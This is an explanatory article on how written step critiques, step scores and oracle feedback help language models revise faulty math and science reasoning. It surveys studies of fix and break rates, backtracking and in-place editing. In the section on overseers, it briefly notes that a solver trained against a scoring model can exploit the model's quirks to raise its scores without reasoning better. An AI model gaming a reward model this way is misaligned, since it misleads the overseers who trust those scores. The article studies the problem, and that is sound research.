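# Using step critiques to guide the revision of faulty reasoning

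## What a step critique is and how it guides a revision

A step critique is a written judgement on a solution that a language model has worked out step by step. It identifies a wrong step, explains the error, and sometimes supplies a correction. Language models solve mathematics and science problems more reliably when they write out their working, and a second program can then inspect that working. The second program may give each step a score. It may also write a critique, which the first model can use to revise its solution.

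A written critique takes more computation than a numerical score because the second program has to generate a passage of text. So it matters whether a model repairs more solutions when it receives an explanation of its error than when it receives only the location of a drop in score.

### Steps, first errors and scores

The solver is the model that writes and revises the solution. Papers also call it the generator, the policy or the actor. Its written working is a reasoning trace. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count every line of the working as part of the trace, including the line with the final answer. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solver to write one step per line. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025),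 in *GenPRM*, thought that line breaks could divide the working too finely, so they made the solver number its steps instead.

The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the steps before it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had annotators stop at that step, because a later step may follow correctly from a false one, and it is then unclear whether to call the later step wrong. Uesato and colleagues used a slightly wider definition. Their annotators marked the first step that either states something incorrect or makes the correct solution unreachable unless the solver undoes that step, so a true statement that leads to a dead end also counts.

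A trace can contain an error and still end in the right answer. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, a model sorting four words alphabetically drops "hypochlorite" from the list at its fourth step, yet prints all four words in the right order. Of the 300 traces on logical-deduction puzzles in their dataset, 45 end in the right answer, but annotators found mistakes in 294, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with faulty working. The team had picked tasks on which the model did badly, and the share of right answers with faulty working is much lower elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues measured 3.4% for their best system on school word problems. A critic that objects to such a trace is correct about the step even though the answer is right, which complicates any count of the critic's false alarms.

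A step score is a number for how likely a step is to be correct, with no reason given. A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution, not only its final answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score of step t as a probability:

r_t = P(step t contains no error | question, steps 1 to t)

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct, and use the result as the score for the whole solution. Their training data consisted of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Zhao and colleagues used less human labour by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reached the known answer. That count measures whether a solver can still succeed from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, and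 the team observed many wrong steps from which some continuations recovered. To address this, they compared the success rate before and after each step, then discarded every solution on which a second model's judgement disagreed with the resulting labels, which removed about half of the data.

### Critics that write before they score

A critic is the model that reads the solution and writes the critique. It may be a separate model or the solver itself under a different prompt. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) lists process reward models and critics as two kinds of tool, but newer designs combine them. An ordinary process reward model outputs only a number. GenPRM first writes an analysis of the step, then writes and runs a short piece of code to check it, and finally answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The probability of "Yes"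 is the step score. Because models of this type produce a written analysis as well as a score, *PRO-Step* (2026) describes them as identifying errors as well as scoring steps. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for laboratory protocols in biology, predicts a judgement and an error type for each step but does not write an explanation.

A critique's written explanation deserves some suspicion. Zhao and colleagues filtered their training examples by comparing labels with labels, so apart from what the executed code could confirm, the filter didn't check whether the explanations were good. A critic trained this way can flag the right step but give the wrong reason, and a solver that acts on that reason may then revise the step incorrectly.

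### Ranking or revising

A developer can use a verifier in two ways. One is to rank finished solutions. In this method, usually called best-of-N, the solver writes N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem to test this method. The solver gets no feedback from the verifier, and if none of the N solutions is right, ranking cannot help.

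The other way is to send the verifier's message back. The solver reads its own solution together with the critique and writes a new solution. This can produce a right answer that no earlier draft contained. It can also turn a right solution into a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues use GenPRM in both roles. In outline, the revision loop is short:

```
solution = solver(problem)
repeat up to R times:
    critique = critic(problem, solution)
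    if critique reports no error:
        return solution
    solution = solver(problem, solution, critique)
return solution
```

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) and *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) use nearly the same loop. *Self-Refine* keeps all the earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt so that the solver does not repeat a mistake, while Chen passes on only the latest draft and critique. Neither loop checks the solution from the last round, so any error introduced by the final revision goes unnoticed. Because the solver rewrites the whole trace, it may also change correct steps that came before the fault.

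### Four levels of feedback

The messages that a critic sends vary in how much information they contain. Call this the feedback level, and take a small invented problem. A coat costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes a further 10% off the reduced price, and charges £5 for delivery. What does the customer pay? The solver writes:

1. 25% of £80 is £20.
2. The reduced price is £80 − £20 = £60.
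3. 10% of £80 is £8, so the price falls to £60 − £8 = £52.
4. With delivery, the customer pays £52 + £5 = £57.

The right answer is £59. Step 3 is the first error. Step 4 adds correctly and merely inherits the wrong price.

| Feedback level | Message to the solver |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The solution is wrong." |
| Location | "The solution is wrong. The first error is in step 3." |
| Explanation | "The first error is in step 3. It takes 10% of the original price, but the second discount applies to the reduced price." |
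| Correction | "The first error is in step 3. It takes 10% of the original price, but the second discount applies to the reduced price. 10% of £60 is £6, so the price falls to £54." |

Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.12 and 0.35. Zhao and colleagues turn scores into right-or-wrong labels with a threshold of 0.5, which makes step 3 the first step labelled wrong. A system with step scores can therefore send the first two messages in the table without a critic, but only a critique can add the explanation and the correction.

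If an experiment finds that a full critique helps more than a bare "try again", the gain may come entirely from knowing which step is faulty, which a score would also have shown. A fair test of the explanation compares the full critique with a message that only identifies the same step.

Corrections also risk answer leakage, because a critique may contain the correct answer, which the solver can copy instead of repairing its reasoning. In the coat problem, the correction stops one addition short of the answer, but if the error had been in the last step, the correction would have been the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an extreme case. The solver adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, and the critique identifies the wrong digit and gives the correct one, 4, which leaves the solver nothing to work out. A success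 rate on tasks like this measures whether the solver can follow an edit instruction.

### What a revision gains and loses

Whether the loop raises accuracy depends on a balance of repairs against damage. Assume a single round in which the solver rewrites flagged solutions and leaves the others alone. Then

accuracy after revision = A − A·f·b + (1 − A)·d·g

where A is the solver's initial accuracy. The middle term is the loss: the critic flags a share f of the right solutions, and a share b of those, the break rate, are wrong after revision. The last term is the gain: the critic flags a share d of the wrong solutions, and a share g of those, the fix rate, are right after revision.

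A fairly good critic might flag 70% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones, and a solver might then fix 40% of the flagged wrong solutions and break 25% of the flagged right ones.

| | Solver at 60% | Solver at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by breaking right solutions, A·f·b | 3.0 points | 4.75 points |
| Gained by fixing wrong solutions, (1 − A)·d·g | 11.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Accuracy after revision | 68.2% | about 91.7% |

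The same critic, with the same rates, helps the weaker solver and harms the stronger one because the stronger solver has few wrong solutions to fix and many right ones that a revision could make wrong. The gains and losses cancel when A/(1 − A) = d·g/(f·b), which with these numbers happens at an accuracy of about 85%.

The four rates will change with A. The problems that a strong solver still gets wrong tend to be the hard ones, so its fix rate on them may well be lower than 40%, which would make its position worse than the table shows. If "right" refers only to the final answer, then f includes solutions with a right answer and a real flaw in the working, like those in the dataset of Tyen and colleagues.

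The identity also separates two effects that a single accuracy figure combines. The quality of the flags determines f and d, and the content of the message affects accuracy through b and g. To test whether explanations help, one should hold the flags fixed, change the message, and measure the fix rate and the break rate. Even then, part of the fix rate does not depend on the message, because a solver that simply tries the problem again will sometimes succeed. A blind retry, which is a second attempt with no information about the first, provides the baseline for this effect.

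### Where the idea came from

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques that would help human evaluators catch flaws in summaries. They found that larger models could also use the critiques to improve their own summaries. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues used a single model to draft, comment and revise in a loop. The same year, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model turn a pass-or-fail signal into a written note on what went wrong, which it kept in memory for the next attempt. Lightman and colleagues supplied step labels at a scale that made scoring individual steps practical. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that the gains earlier work had reported on reasoning tasks came from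 an answer key inside the loop.

They asked a model for an answer, asked it to review that answer, and then asked the question again with the review included. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%. GPT-4's first drop is close to the invented 95% case above, and the identity explains why. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round, so low initial accuracy doesn't prevent a drop when the break rate is high enough.

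With the answer key in the loop, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose instead, to 84.3%. The key stops the loop whenever the answer is already right, which sets f to zero and d to one in the identity, so no right answer can become wrong. The rise implies that the model fixed about 35% of its wrong answers over at most two rounds. The implied figure on CommonSenseQA is 57%, but that test is multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong already narrows the choice. The key provides oracle feedback, which is known to be correct because it comes from an answer key, human labels or an exact checker.

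Madaan and colleagues had encountered the same problem. Their loop improved dialogue, code and constrained writing, but the gain on mathematics was only 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to over 5 points.

Huang and colleagues' tests provide good evidence that self-review failed to help the models, but good evidence of serious harm for only some of them. Except for GPT-3.5, the models answered only 200 questions per dataset, and the wording of the review prompt made a large difference. Llama-2 lost 18.5 points in the first round with one wording and 4 with another. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point with the mildest wording, which is one answer out of 200.

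Researchers also disagree in principle about whether a model should gain from reviewing its own answer. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer did not give the correct one to begin with, and suggest that a request for review is just extra text that may pull the model away from its best response. Saunders and colleagues had already argued that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. The coat problem shows why this might be true, since checking step 3 only requires looking at the phrase "off the reduced price", while avoiding the error requires keeping track of that phrase throughout the calculation. Whether a given model benefits from this difference has to be measured.

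Later work has weakened the claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued writing, even without special training for long reasoning. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own, and such a test doesn't measure how often a review would make a right solution wrong.

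That loss also persists with newer models. In Chen's runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one solver had a stated accuracy of 90.2% on its own but never scored above 80.0% inside a critique loop. These are single runs, and one run on 30 problems cannot produce a score of 90.2%, so the baseline was probably measured differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why a stated fault matters to overseers

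Even when a score would serve the solver equally well, people who supervise language models have a reason to want critiques, because they can check what a critique claims. If a process reward model gives step 3 a score of 0.12, a supervisor can only trust the number or redo the step, whereas if a critic writes that the second discount applies to the reduced price, the supervisor can check that claim against the problem. This advantage grows with the difficulty of the task. Saunders and colleagues had hard tasks in mind because they were working on scalable oversight, the problem of how to give good feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate directly.

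In their experiment, people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them with model-written critiques on the screen. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Critiques could also lead people to accept plausible but false objections, so the writers of the misleading summaries judged the objections that readers submitted. They accepted 71% from readers with critiques and 73% from readers without. The critiques therefore did not noticeably lower the quality of the objections, at least for summaries of fairly short texts.

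Step scores have some of this advantage over a single score for the final answer. Lightman and colleagues argue that step-level supervision specifies where an error occurs and is easier for humans to interpret, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds that it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But the scores themselves are still opaque. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that scoring models learn from imperfect labels, and that a solver trained directly against a scoring model's output can exploit that model's quirks to raise its scores without reasoning any better. An overseer who sees only the scores would mistake this for better reasoning.

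Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could judge whether a summary was flawed, using a yes-or-no score, with how well they could describe the flaw in a critique. The scores contained information that the critiques left out, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing as the models grew larger.

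## Revising with correct feedback: what locating the error is worth

A critique loop can fail because the critic misjudges the solution or because the solver cannot use a correct judgement. To separate these causes, researchers give the solver oracle feedback, which is known to be correct, so any remaining failures come from the solver. Some of these experiments give only the position of the first error, so they also show how much the location helps without an explanation of the error.

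### What a location saves

An error's location can help on its own because it shows which part of the work to keep. Suppose a solution has L steps, the solver gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The whole solution is right with probability p^L. A solver told only that its answer is wrong has to start again, so it needs 1/p^L attempts on average, or L/p^L steps. If an exact checker reads each step as soon as the solver writes it, the solver redoes only the steps that fail. Each step takes 1/p tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of L/p steps.

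In a critique loop the checker usually reads a finished draft. The solver can keep the steps before the first error, but it has to discard everything it wrote from there on. Step i fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds, and each failure means rewriting L − i + 1 steps, so the expected total is

L + ((1 − p)/p) · L(L + 1)/2

For p = 0.9 and L = 20, a whole draft is right about 12% of the time, and the costs compare as follows.

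| What the checker reports | Steps written, on average |
|---|---|
| Whether the finished draft is right | 164.5 |
| Where the finished draft first goes wrong | 43.3 |
| Whether each step is right, as the solver writes it | 22.2 |

The gap widens quickly with length. At 40 steps, starting again costs about 2,700 steps on average, while redoing single steps costs 44.

The arithmetic assumes that the checker is never wrong and that retries do not depend on the failed attempt. The second assumption often fails for real solvers, because a solver that has misread the problem will probably misread it again. The steps of a real solution also differ in difficulty. If the solver has only a 5% chance of getting one of the 20 steps right, starting again takes nearly 3,000 steps on average and redoing single steps takes 41, so locating the error saves even more work. But if the chance on that step is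 zero, a location will not help, because it only preserves the earlier steps and no number of retries will fix the faulty one. An explanation of the error might help, because it could raise the chance that the rewritten step is right.

### When the checker is wrong

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove how much of this advantage remains when the checker is a learned model that makes mistakes. They assume only that the solver's next step is correct with probability at least α after any correct partial solution it has produced. The steps need not be independent. The chance that a draft of L steps is entirely correct may then be as low as α^L.

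Their procedure asks the solver for a next step, has the verifier judge it, and asks again after a rejection. With one solver, it allows about (1/α) · ln(L/δ) tries per step, where δ is the accepted risk of running out of tries on a problem the solver could have finished. If the verifier rejects them all, the procedure outputs "I don't know". For α = 0.1, L = 20 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 76 tries per step, or roughly 1,500 tries for the whole solution. The same solver could have as little as a 1 in 10^20 chance of writing a correct draft in a single attempt.

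The verifier can err in two directions. It makes a soundness mistake when it places the first error too late or misses it altogether, and a completeness mistake when it places the first error too early. A late flag lets a wrong step into the solution, and the solver builds on it. An early flag usually costs only another try. Balcan and colleagues' bounds reflect this difference:

- The system outputs a wrong solution with probability at most ε_s, the rate of soundness mistakes.
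- It outputs "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where ε_c is the rate of completeness mistakes and γ is the share of problems on which the solver meets the α condition.

A verifier that never flags late never lets a wrong solution through, however often it flags early, but it can be very slow to train. To find the right checking rule among 1,000 candidates by learning from its mistakes, a verifier needs only about 10 mistakes if it may err in both directions, but can need 999 if it may never flag late. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single late flag reduces the total from 999 mistakes to one.

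Early flags can also do indirect harm, because a solver may propose worse steps after an unjustified rejection. The proof constructs a solver that rarely proposes a particular bad step unless the verifier has wrongly rejected a good one. A verifier trained only on the solver's exchanges with a perfect checker has no training examples of this behaviour and may accept the bad step. Balcan and colleagues show that training the verifier on its own exchanges, with labels from a perfect checker, avoids the problem.

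The guarantees hold only if the set of candidate rules includes a perfect one and if each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. The α condition also requires Uesato and colleagues' wider definition of an error, which includes dead ends. Otherwise the solver could reach a correct partial solution that it cannot finish.

### Going back to the faulty step

Tyen and colleagues directly measured how much it helps to know where an error is. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three people labelled each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the first error was. The bracket traces follow a rigid format, so a program labelled most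 of them. About 85% of the traces used in the revision experiment have wrong final answers, because the team wanted as many errors as possible.

They call their method backtracking:

1. The model writes a trace at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next word.
2. The label gives the position of the first error. If there is no error, the trace stays as it is.
3. A program removes the faulty step and everything after it, and the model writes that step again at temperature 1, which makes its output vary.
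4. The new step is often identical to the old one, so the program draws eight versions and looks for one that differs.
5. The model continues from the new step to the end at temperature 0.

The prompt never mentions an error. The error's location affects only where the program cuts the trace and which step it rejects if the model generates it again, so any gain comes without explaining the error to the model. As a control, Tyen and colleagues cut the traces at random positions.

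| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true / random location | Right answers broken: true / random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% |

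Backtracking from the true error location fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as backtracking from a random location. The ratio is highest for the bracket task, which has the longest traces, and a random step in a long trace is seldom the error. Even with the true location, the model fixed fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task. It had only one round of revision, so a second mistake later in the trace could leave the answer wrong. In arithmetic, at least 17 of the 255 wrong answers came from traces in which the annotators had found no faulty step, and backtracking does not change those traces.

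Random cuts are an imperfect control. Some fall before the error and so remove it, just as the true cuts do. Others change nothing, because the random draw sometimes returns "no mistake". Generating a fresh solution would have been a better baseline, since a system can always do that when it knows an answer is wrong. The experiment shows that cutting at the error works better than cutting at a random step, but not that it works better than starting again.

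The figures for broken answers come from very few traces. Backtracking broke 5 of 45 right answers in word sorting and 3 of 45 in the shuffled-objects task. Tyen and colleagues use the shuffled-objects task to show how much initial accuracy matters. If the rates of fixed and broken answers stayed the same, a solver that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second projection is probably too pessimistic, because with correct labels, backtracking can break a right answer only if the working behind it contains an error, and strong solvers produce fewer such traces.

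### How accurate a locator has to be

Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of varying quality to see how accurate one must be for backtracking to help. A locator with 70% accuracy gives the error's true position 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, once the locator reached about 60 to 70% accuracy, backtracking fixed a larger percentage of the wrong answers than it broke of the right ones.

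This threshold applies to a solver that starts at about 50% accuracy. At 90%, the loop improves accuracy only if the fix rate is more than nine times the break rate, so the locator has to be much better than the simulation suggests, or at least much less likely to flag a correct answer.

The models of 2023 did not reach even the lower threshold. GPT-4, the best of the five that Tyen and colleagues tested, gave the exact position of the first error, or correctly reported none, in 52.9% of cases. The team also trained a small classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It beat a prompted PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%. Later critics are far more capable, but the 2023 results explain why a solver could then gain from being given the correct location of an error, while a loop that relied on the solver's own reviews often failed.

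### Does it matter what the message contains?

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion about feedback in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of 100 small graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It succeeded on 16% at the first attempt and nearly 40% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from an exact checker. It hardly mattered whether the checker reported only that the colouring was wrong, named one conflicting pair, or listed every conflict. Fifteen independent attempts with no feedback also reached 40%.

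In another comparison, GPT-4 wrote the feedback while the exact checker decided when to stop. The result was again 40%, although much of the feedback described conflicts that did not exist. On this task, the gain evidently came from making many attempts and reliably recognising a success.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to other problems. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but disguises the names, so a move might be called "succumb" and the condition for making it "pain". GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In the feedback conditions, its prompt contained all its earlier attempts and the checker's responses, while in the resampling conditions it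 received only the original problem each time.

| Domain | One attempt | Verdict only | First error | All errors | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

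The team concluded that the content of the feedback made little difference, and that GPT-4 was mainly useful as a source of guesses. Three of the four rows fit this view. With only 100 instances per domain, the differences of two to four points between feedback levels could easily be due to chance.

Blocksworld is an exception, because naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% with a bare verdict to 87%, a difference far too large to be chance. Of the 60 instances that GPT-4 failed at the first attempt, it solved 20 after a bare verdict, 28 with resampling, and 47 when the first error was named. Ten extra samples added only four more. Resampling uses fewer tokens per attempt because the prompt does not grow, but on this task it would need many more attempts to match the results of naming the first error, if it ever did.

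The difference between domains may come from what the message lets the solver do. A plan is a sequence, so a solver that knows the first impossible move can keep the moves before it and rewrite the rest, as in the calculation for a finished draft. A colouring has no such order, and recolouring one point to resolve a conflict can create a new conflict. In the Game of 24, the message gives only the value of the proposed expression, so the solver learns neither which step is faulty nor how to find a better expression.

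Mystery Blocksworld needs a different explanation, because its plans are also sequences and its checker gives the same kind of message. GPT-4 solved only 4% of its problems at the first attempt. A solver that seldom finds a valid next move when the names are unfamiliar will gain little from learning which move to replace. This explanation is an inference from the table, and Stechly and colleagues (2024) did not test it.

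The Blocksworld result also does not isolate the value of locating the error, because the message both identifies the impossible move and explains which condition it violates. The result does show that correct content can help much more than a verdict alone on a task that the solver partly understands. Listing every error helped no more than giving only the first, as one would expect if later errors often follow from the first and disappear once the solver corrects it.

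### How far near-complete feedback goes

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how close solvers could come to perfect scores with the best feedback the team could arrange. When a solver answers a question incorrectly, a feedback model sees the correct answer, and a full solution where one exists, and writes a message about which step is wrong and how to proceed. The solver tries again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the feedback but leaves intermediate results visible.

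The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks, including AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the Llama models, the team compared three kinds of feedback: a bare "wrong", the solver's feedback on its own work after seeing the correct answer, and feedback from a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini.

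Richer feedback helped in every case. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's messages, 26.7 points more than with verdicts alone, and 96.5% on GPQA, a gain of 10.6 points. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME. All the conditions allowed the same number of rounds and stopped at the first right answer, so these gains come from the content of the messages and add to the evidence that content matters. The messages combine location, explanation and advice on the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

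Progress was fast for two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The ceiling was below 100% where the feedback was faulty. The best solvers ended 15 to 25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. On an artificial task that applies the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds.

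A second model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two Claude solvers never got right. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset and solver, to "feedback resistance", the failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. On a sample, human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels. The category also includes cases where the solver attempts the correction but lacks the skill to carry it out, as may have happened on the base-16 task.

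Some of the behaviour seems to be repetition. On multiple-choice questions, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would eventually reach the right one, yet the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. The team tried raising the temperature a little each round, which made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already given improved scores more, but they remained below the ceiling, so repetition accounts for only part of the shortfall.

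Jiang and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- **Confidence.** In the 2025 version of the paper, the probability that a model assigned to its first answer did not predict how much it later improved.
- **Familiarity.** Models did not consistently do better or worse on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- **Length of reasoning.** Problems that need more steps were not clearly more likely to remain unsolved.
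- **Difficult questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so a fixed group of hard questions cannot explain the result.

These tests make some simple explanations unlikely, but they do not identify the cause. The team offered no mechanism and suggested, as a next step, training solvers to use feedback.

### Editing the solution instead of sending a message

One possible cause is the format of the conversation. The solver's wrong draft stays in the prompt, where the error may keep influencing the solver. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having someone correct the faulty passage in the draft and delete the text that depends on it. The model then continues from the corrected point. This is close to backtracking, except that the editor supplies the new passage.

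In the automated tests on mathematics and science, GPT-5-mini was given the correct answer and wrote a critique that pointed to the earliest critical error and suggested a fix. In the ordinary condition, the solver received this critique as a message. In the in-place condition, a second GPT-5-mini agent used it to edit the draft. The in-place condition did better on all five benchmarks tested and required less writing, because the solver did not have to reproduce the steps it had already got right.

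This comparison changes two things at once, so Choi and colleagues added an intermediate condition in which the solver received the edited draft as a new message, with the full conversation still in the prompt. The table shows the share of problems that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, solved within nine rounds.

| Dataset and solver | First draft | Critique as a message | Edited draft as a message | Edit and continue |
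|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| GPQA, Qwen | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that revision improves both from putting the correction in the right place and from continuing from a clean draft, without the old conversation. On GPQA, most of the gain came from placing the correction. For Gemma, the final 1.6 points are two questions out of 126. On MATH-hard, a set of difficult competition problems, placing the correction made almost no difference for Qwen, and nearly all the improvement came from continuing from the clean draft.

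All the conditions began with a critique that identified the error, so "localization" here means applying a correction at the right place, not finding that place. The result suggests that some solvers fail to correct an error even when they have its location. It also depends on the editor, GPT-5-mini, which made an appropriate edit only 40.6% of the time on MATH-hard with Gemma. When it failed, it had often repaired the passage incompletely or left in text that depended on the error. A careful human editor might do better. But GPT-5-mini is also a much stronger model than the solvers, and whenever it writes a correct passage into the draft, it solves part of the problem for them.

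The team could examine revisions more closely on logic puzzles, because a program can check every cell of the answer grid. When solvers received messages, they kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. As the conversation grew, though, they corrected fewer of the cells that the feedback named, and fewer still of the wrong cells that it did not name. When the team removed the older messages from the prompt, solvers became somewhat more likely to damage correct cells, but two of the three became better at fixing errors that the feedback had not mentioned. A long history therefore seems to help solvers preserve correct cells but also to make errors harder to fix.

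### How much remains when the fix is withheld

This study's most direct evidence on the value of locating an error comes from weaker feedback that identifies the faulty part of the draft but does not say how to correct it. In the edit-and-continue condition, the solver must supply the missing reasoning itself, much as in backtracking.

| Dataset and solver | First draft | Message: fault only / with fix | Edit and continue: fault only / with fix |
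|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Gemma | 49.2% | 67.0% / 82.8% | 72.2% / 87.6% |
| GPQA, Qwen | 10.3% | 15.9% / 46.0% | 23.0% / 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma | 5.6% | 11.1% / 27.0% | 15.1% / 53.2% |

On MATH-hard, knowing what was wrong gave Gemma more than half of the gain it made with a suggested fix. On GPQA, the share was between about a sixth and a quarter. This fits the earlier arithmetic. Gemma solved about half of the mathematics problems unaided, so it had a fair chance of writing a better step once it knew which one to replace. Both models solved few of the science questions, and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge won't gain it by retrying a step.

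The comparison probably overstates how much a suggested fix contributes to reasoning. The model that proposed the fixes had the answers, and although the team removed direct statements of the final answer, a detailed correction on a short science question can still reveal much of it. The comparison also lacks a condition in which the feedback explains the error at length without correcting it, so the extra gain could come from understanding the error better or from being given the next step.

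## Experiments that vary how much the critique says

In most of the experiments so far, the feedback came from an answer key or an exact checker. When a model writes the critique, some of its explanations will be wrong. Researchers can test whether these explanations still help the solver by holding the flags fixed and changing only the message.

### The same flags with and without reasons

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, makes this comparison. Its critic is a panel of four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Each juror reads the problem and the numbered trace and lists the defects it finds. Each entry gives the step numbers, a description of the mistake, a quotation as evidence, and a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal). The jurors then debate their lists. A moderator, which is given the discussion but not the trace,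 chooses the next speaker and writes up the defects that a majority endorsed or no juror contested.

The solver, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, or 1,920 traces in all. The traces averaged about 13,000 tokens, and 1,536 of them (80.0%) ended in the right answer. The jury found at least one defect above neutral in 372 of the 384 wrong solutions and 505 of the 1,536 right ones, a total of 877 traces.

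The solver then retried each flagged problem under two conditions. Both prompts contained the problem, the old trace, and an instruction to solve the problem from scratch, using the flags to decide which parts of the old approach to distrust. One prompt listed only the numbers of the flagged steps. The other also gave the severity and description of each defect.

| | Step numbers only | With diagnosis and severity |
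|---|---|---|
| Right answers after the retry | 624 of 877 (71.2%) | 668 of 877 (76.2%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 181 of 372 (48.7%) |
| Right answers broken | 27 of 505 (5.3%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) |

The accounting identity turns these rates into accuracy over all 1,920 traces. Here A is 0.800, the jury flags f = 505/1,536 = 0.329 of the right solutions, and it flags d = 372/384 = 0.969 of the wrong ones. In percentage points:

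- Step numbers only: 80.0 − 1.4 + 7.6 = 86.2
- With diagnosis and severity: 80.0 − 0.9 + 9.4 = 88.5

Since f and d are the same in both lines, the 2.3-point difference comes from the message, which led to 35 more fixes and nine fewer breaks. The losses are small, even though the jury flagged a third of the right solutions, because this solver seldom abandoned a right answer. At the 25% break rate in the earlier invented example, the same flags would have caused a loss of 6.6 points.

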